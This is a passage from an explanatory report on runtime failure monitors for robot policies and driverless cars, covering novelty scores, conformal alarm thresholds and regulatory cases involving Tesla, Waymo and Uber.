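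| Physical, picking up cubes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Novelty was a much better sign of failure here than on Zimmermann and colleagues' photographs. In three of the four simulated tests, a monitor that used novelty had the highest balanced accuracy, although the differences with π0 were tiny. One reason may be that a robot's mistakes change its later camera images. If the gripper drops a cup, the camera then shows a cup on the floor, which doesn't happen in any successful rollout. In that case the failure causes the novelty, so the warning comes after the mistake.

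The timing of the alarms partly supports this explanation. With OpenVLA, FIPER's first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed rollout and ReAP's came 33% through, counting a missed failure as 100%. With Fast-WAM, however, both averaged 59%. Liu and colleagues' preferred measure gives more credit for earlier alarms, and ReAP scored best on it in all four simulated tests and two of the three physical ones. An alarm at the start of a failed rollout gets the most credit, though perhaps nothing has gone wrong yet. In simulations that mix several tasks, a monitor could get some of this credit by recognising the tasks that the policy usually fails.

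STAC did poorly in most of these tests, but the tests leave out the half of Sentinel that checks progress and use different policies from the original experiments. On the physical robot, ReAP was best or tied for best on every task, though sometimes by less than 0.01. The researchers recorded its alarms but didn't let them change the robot's movements, so the trials don't show whether stopping or replanning after an alarm would have prevented failures.

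In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how changed conditions affect a hidden-state probe. They started from SAFE and added rollouts with distracting objects on the table or reworded instructions, both when training the probe and when setting its alarm threshold. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged over nine alarm settings.

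| Test | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Physical, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Physical, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every comparison, but on the physical robot with π0, both did worse than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm scores well when most rollouts fail, as they did here, and the monitors' average scores include some very strict settings that miss many failures. Even so, the physical results are much weaker than the simulated ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", but they compute it only over the nine settings, and an always-on alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so this figure can't be compared with the AUROCs of other monitors.

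### Setting the alarm threshold

Robot monitors often choose their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores. It needs only a set of successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor. Risk scores tend to change as a task proceeds, so the threshold varies with time. A simple version has three steps:

1. Estimate the average score μ_t at each time t from some successful rollouts.
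2. For each of n other successful rollouts, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds that average.
3. Sort these n excesses and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. Call it q. The alarm threshold at time t is μ_t + q.

With 19 rollouts and α = 10%, q is the 18th smallest excess. A new successful rollout sets off a false alarm only if its excess is larger than q, which makes it one of the two largest of the 20. If the new rollout is just like the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. The guarantee covers the whole rollout, which is more useful to an operator than a false-alarm rate per frame.

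The argument requires the rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. A new kitchen or different lighting can break this condition. Suppose the excesses of successful rollouts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a threshold of 0.9 gives false alarms 10% of the time. If new lighting adds 0.2 to every score, successful rollouts that would have had an excess above 0.7 now set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%. If the change lowers scores instead, false alarms become rarer but the monitor misses more failures. The guarantee is therefore weakest in unfamiliar conditions, which are a large part of why a monitor is needed.

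Rajaprakash and colleagues try to reduce the problem by including altered rollouts in the calibration set. This helps if the alterations resemble the changes the robot will encounter, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't restore the guarantee under arbitrary changes.

Even without any shift, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching almost no failures. With n successful rollouts for calibration, this method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 rollouts. For one physical policy, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 ordinary successes for calibration and nine more under altered conditions. Combining monitors also loosens the limit. ReAP calibrates its two risk estimates separately and raises an alarm if either is too high, so if each has a 5% limit, the combined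 limit is 10%.

### The case for monitors that need no failures

The best argument for novelty scores is that examples of failure are hard to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that nobody can gather examples of every way a robot might fail, and reports that a monitor trained only on successes can still detect failures. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the balanced accuracy of that monitor's score, LogpZO, ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 in simulation and from 0.63 to 0.89 on the physical robot, so the claim holds for some policies and tasks but barely for others.

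Perception errors are plentiful. The detector that Zimmermann and colleagues monitored missed about a third of the people in ordinary photographs, and a developer can find such errors by running a detector on any labelled dataset. Scarcity is therefore a weak defence for ignoring perception errors, and a developer who does so loses a great deal of accuracy. Failures of a whole system are scarcer. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot reliable enough to deploy will seldom fail outright, even if its learned components often make mistakes. Physical failures also take time and can break things.

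Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely on simulated rollouts and used physical ones only to set its threshold. It outperformed a probe trained on a smaller number of physical rollouts. This weakens the defence for tasks that a simulator can reproduce well.

A second argument is that a monitor trained on past failures may miss a new kind of failure. The results for sketches, where ViM did better than KGFP, support this. But novelty scores also become less accurate in new conditions. Park and colleagues tested monitors for OpenVLA in simulation on tasks held out from the monitors' training. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 on known tasks to 0.51 on new ones for Mahalanobis distance, and from 0.76 to 0.64 for a nearest-neighbour score. When a whole task is new, successful rollouts are unfamiliar too, so unfamiliarity no longer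 separates them from failures.

A developer also needs examples of failure to test any monitor, even one trained without them. A few dozen may be enough for a rough test but too few to train a good probe, and a novelty score is then a reasonable choice. If the robot repeats a small number of known tasks, successful rollouts will resemble each other and the score has a fair chance of working. It is less likely to work for a household robot that receives a new instruction every day, because successful rollouts will vary much more.

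## What has happened in vehicles on public roads?

Public evidence about vehicles on the road is much more limited than the evidence from laboratories. Tesla and Waymo, which appear in most of the cases below, publish little about whether their cars compute a novelty score, where they set its threshold or how often it is right. Most of what is known comes from regulators' files, recall notices and documents that the companies had to submit.

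Even simple counts can be hard to get. In January 2026, California officials asked Waymo how many of its driverless taxis had stalled during a blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo (2026) disclosed the total in a filing three weeks later, after first claiming that it was confidential. The records document crashes, stops and complaints, but readers usually have to infer what the software was computing at the time.

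### Cameras that could not see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024.

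NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

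A warning just before impact gives the driver too little time to stop. If a car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car covers 47 metres before braking begins and another 70 before it stops. To prevent a collision, the warning has to come almost four seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at 70 mph, and earlier if the driver has stopped paying attention.

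Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That does not mean it would have prevented them, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six.

The nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because crash records leave out every occasion when it warned the driver in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

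In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a step that Chakraborty (2026) says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six incidents for study. In it, NHTSA extends its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", although it did not yet know which cars had the update.

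In July it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes these questions about the monitor:

- How does the system identify an obscured view, for example by "confidence scores" or "sensor status monitoring", and how long does that take?
- What confidence value triggers each alert to the driver?
- Which conditions of poor visibility can the system not recognise?
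- How many true and false positives and negatives did the monitor produce in testing?
- Why did a 2024 update change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. For each crash, the agency asked for the number of alerts of each type, including any that were not shown to the driver. An alert that was not shown could be correct without helping the driver.

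Most of the answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver alerts and on the individual crashes. The answer on how the system identifies an obscured view was still due in August. No recall or decision to close the investigation had become public by early December 2026. Tesla's answers may not become public, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

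NHTSA names two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many training examples of fog, glare and dust each one had and where its classification threshold lies. These questions suggest that the monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples of bad visibility. If so, it is more like the trained phantom detector GhostBusters than a general novelty score. This is an inference, and Tesla may use other signals as well.

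Glare and fog are among the most predictable problems for a camera, and a vehicle ahead is among the most familiar objects. The case therefore tests self-monitoring, meaning whether a system can detect that its sensors are working badly, rather than strict novelty detection. It is still discouraging for novelty detection, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of glare but none of an object nobody has thought of.

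The monitor and the object detector also depend on the same cameras, so both can fail at once. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle ahead in 1 of 100 encounters with glare, and the monitor misses the glare in 1 of 10. If these failures were independent, both would happen in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the monitor tends to fail on the same images as the detector, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. A sensor that glare doesn't affect would make the two failures less likely to coincide. One of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

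NHTSA also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements were accurate. In one, Tesla cited the miles its fleet had driven as the reason that FSD could "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Those miles can't establish this, because the claim includes scenarios the fleet has not encountered, although a larger fleet does collect more rare events that can become training data.

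In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. These included the collisions with first responders' vehicles that had prompted the investigation. NHTSA said the danger arose when a disengaged driver met a situation beyond what Autopilot could detect and respond to. A driver who has stopped watching depends on the system to detect when it can't handle a situation.

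### A monitor that was not running

A monitor can also fail because the software does not run it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a recall of cars with its fourth-generation driving computer. A neural network was supposed to detect blocked cameras. From software release 2023.32.4, it was "not scheduled to run" on the camera in the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, unless the driver had FSD on. Drivers who used the more basic Autosteer functions therefore got no warning if that camera was blocked.

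This broke a UN steering rule, Regulation 79, which requires the system to give an alert and prevent lane changes when the camera is blinded. Tesla fixed the fault with a software update. It argued that the cars had posed no unreasonable risk, because other cameras covered overlapping areas, a network that uses video could still make lane changes safe, and the remaining blindness checks were working.

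That argument may well be right about a single blocked camera, but redundancy and self-monitoring serve different purposes. Overlapping cameras let the car cope with the loss of one, while the alert prompts somebody to clean it before a second one fails. The fault was also unrelated to the network's accuracy, so testing the network alone, with any of the metrics used for OOD detectors, would not have revealed that the car wasn't running the network.

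### Braking with nothing ahead

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that some Teslas slowed suddenly on clear roads, which drivers called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, covers about 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that would explain the slowdown, and many reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road.

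NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation without requiring any action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, which may explain much of the fall. But complaints also rose when the problem was in the news, so their number is an unreliable guide to how often it occurred.

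The file doesn't show what the software detected. NHTSA says that some of Tesla's data "aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is consistent with cameras misreading shadows that radar would have ignored, but it doesn't prove it, because other parts of the software changed too. Shadows on a sunny road are very familiar, so a novelty score would probably not have flagged them. As with the projected pedestrians in Nassi and colleagues' experiments, the software had to determine whether an object was there.

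At least one episode of false braking had a simpler cause. In late 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an FSD software update. According to its recall report, a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer could produce wrong estimates of other vehicles' speeds and so trigger emergency braking. The scene outside was ordinary, so checking the computer for faults would have been more useful than checking whether the image looked unusual.

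### When hundreds of cars ask at once

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote worker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker does not take control of the car. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led many cars to request help at about the same time.

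The failure affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

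According to the timeline in Waymo's later filing, its cars encountered the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car later drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, and staff had to retrieve it by hand in the rest. Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark signals, since traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour caused some of them. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings.

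Averages like these don't show how serious the worst delays were. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The city says first responders moved stalled driverless cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city expects its own figure to be too low because staff have more urgent work than record-keeping during an emergency.

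The phone line for first responders, which could have helped to clear the cars, was slow as well. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later hearing, reports that Waymo blamed these delays on the same surge in requests that had stopped the cars.

A simple model with invented figures shows why requests are much harder to handle when they arrive together. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute. If the cars send their requests independently, random variation will almost never bring the total near 40, and nobody waits long.

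A blackout affects all the cars at once. If each moving car now sends four requests an hour, 800 moving cars would send 53 a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. Cars stop and wait until only 600 are still moving, which is few enough for the staff to keep up. The other 200 are waiting in the street, for an average of five minutes each. If each moving car's request rate doubles again, 500 cars are waiting, for an average of 12.5 minutes.

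| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | Seconds |
| 4 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 500 | 12.5 minutes |

The model does not account for stopped cars blocking other cars, which makes matters worse and may lead to more requests for help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. He suggests, explicitly as speculation, that poor handling of the queue may have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

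A rate of requests that seems manageable over a year can still overwhelm staff on a day when every car requests help for the same reason. This problem differs from the false alarms that result when novel frames are rare, and testing one car at a time would not reveal it. Each request may have been sensible, and the cars seem to have recognised the dark traffic signals in most cases. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

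The backlog would have blocked far less traffic if the cars had pulled over before sending their requests, though a car already in a junction can't always pull over. Smith writes that a system that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be classed as fully responsible for its own fallback.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager said at a March 2026 hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

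This seems sensible, because a signal that looks dark might be dead or might be working but hidden from the camera, and during a known blackout it is much more likely to be dead. The risk is that a car could fail to see a light inside the region that is still working or has come back on. It could then treat a red light as a four-way stop, and nobody would now check. Waymo has not published figures showing how often this happens.

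The remedy also applies only to blackouts. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could stop hundreds of cars for other reasons, and a network failure would also cut them off from remote staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for rules that require backup remote operations. San Francisco wants operators to prepare emergency plans and test them with the city. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, but Waymo's confidentiality claims have kept the city from getting it.

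### A label that kept changing

The best-documented case of uncertain perception is from the night of 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, includes a record of how the software classified her in the last seconds before the collision. Companies rarely make such records public.

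| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not towards the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

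The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the collision, but the software mishandled changes in her classification. It predicted an object's movement partly from its class and partly from its earlier positions, and it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Several successive positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, but a single position gives no direction, so the software had to restart its prediction with each new label.

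The label "other" made things worse because the software assumed that an object with this label was standing still. The system in effect had a class for unknown objects and used it, but this did not make the car drive more cautiously. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. A person and a bicycle are both familiar, but the system couldn't handle the two together in that place.

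By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43 mph. It needed about 26 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s² and had about 23. The software then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Braking immediately would not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the speed of impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

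The changing labels could have served as a warning. A classification that alternates between vehicle and other for a full second is evidence that something is wrong, whatever the confidence in each label. Some of the robot monitors similarly treat inconsistency between successive plans as a warning. The NTSB report includes no test of a monitor that checks for changing labels, and labels may also change often for harmless distant objects, so the number of false alarms such a monitor would have raised is unknown.

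### What the standards and rules require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448 in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as glare filling a working camera's image. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for new hazards after the vehicle goes on sale.

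"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, whether or not the input resembles the network's training data. Glare is a known hazard even if a particular network's training data included little of it. A dangerous combination of familiar objects may be unknown to everyone and still get a low OOD score. The standard therefore doesn't require a novelty detector, although one could help developers find scenarios they had missed. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer requires it.

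ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to define the inputs a component should handle, justify the data they train and test it on, and plan safety measures for when it is in use. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must confirm, revise or withdraw after three years. It sets no minimum AUROC or maximum false-alarm rate for a monitor, so developers must set and justify their own.

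UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 and binding in the countries that apply it, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. The manufacturer must have a way to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing control back. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop on its own. The regulation also covers "unplanned" events, but its examples (roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a truck) are well-known kinds of event with unpredictable timing.

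UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. It requires these systems to alert the driver when they detect that they have reached their limits. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Its drafts rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and reports from vehicles in service, and do not prescribe how systems should recognise unfamiliar inputs.

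The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards. The missing camera check in the B-pillar case violated a specific UN requirement, even without a crash. In the FSD case, NHTSA is still gathering evidence on whether the visibility monitor is defective, more than two years after Tesla reported the fatal crash.
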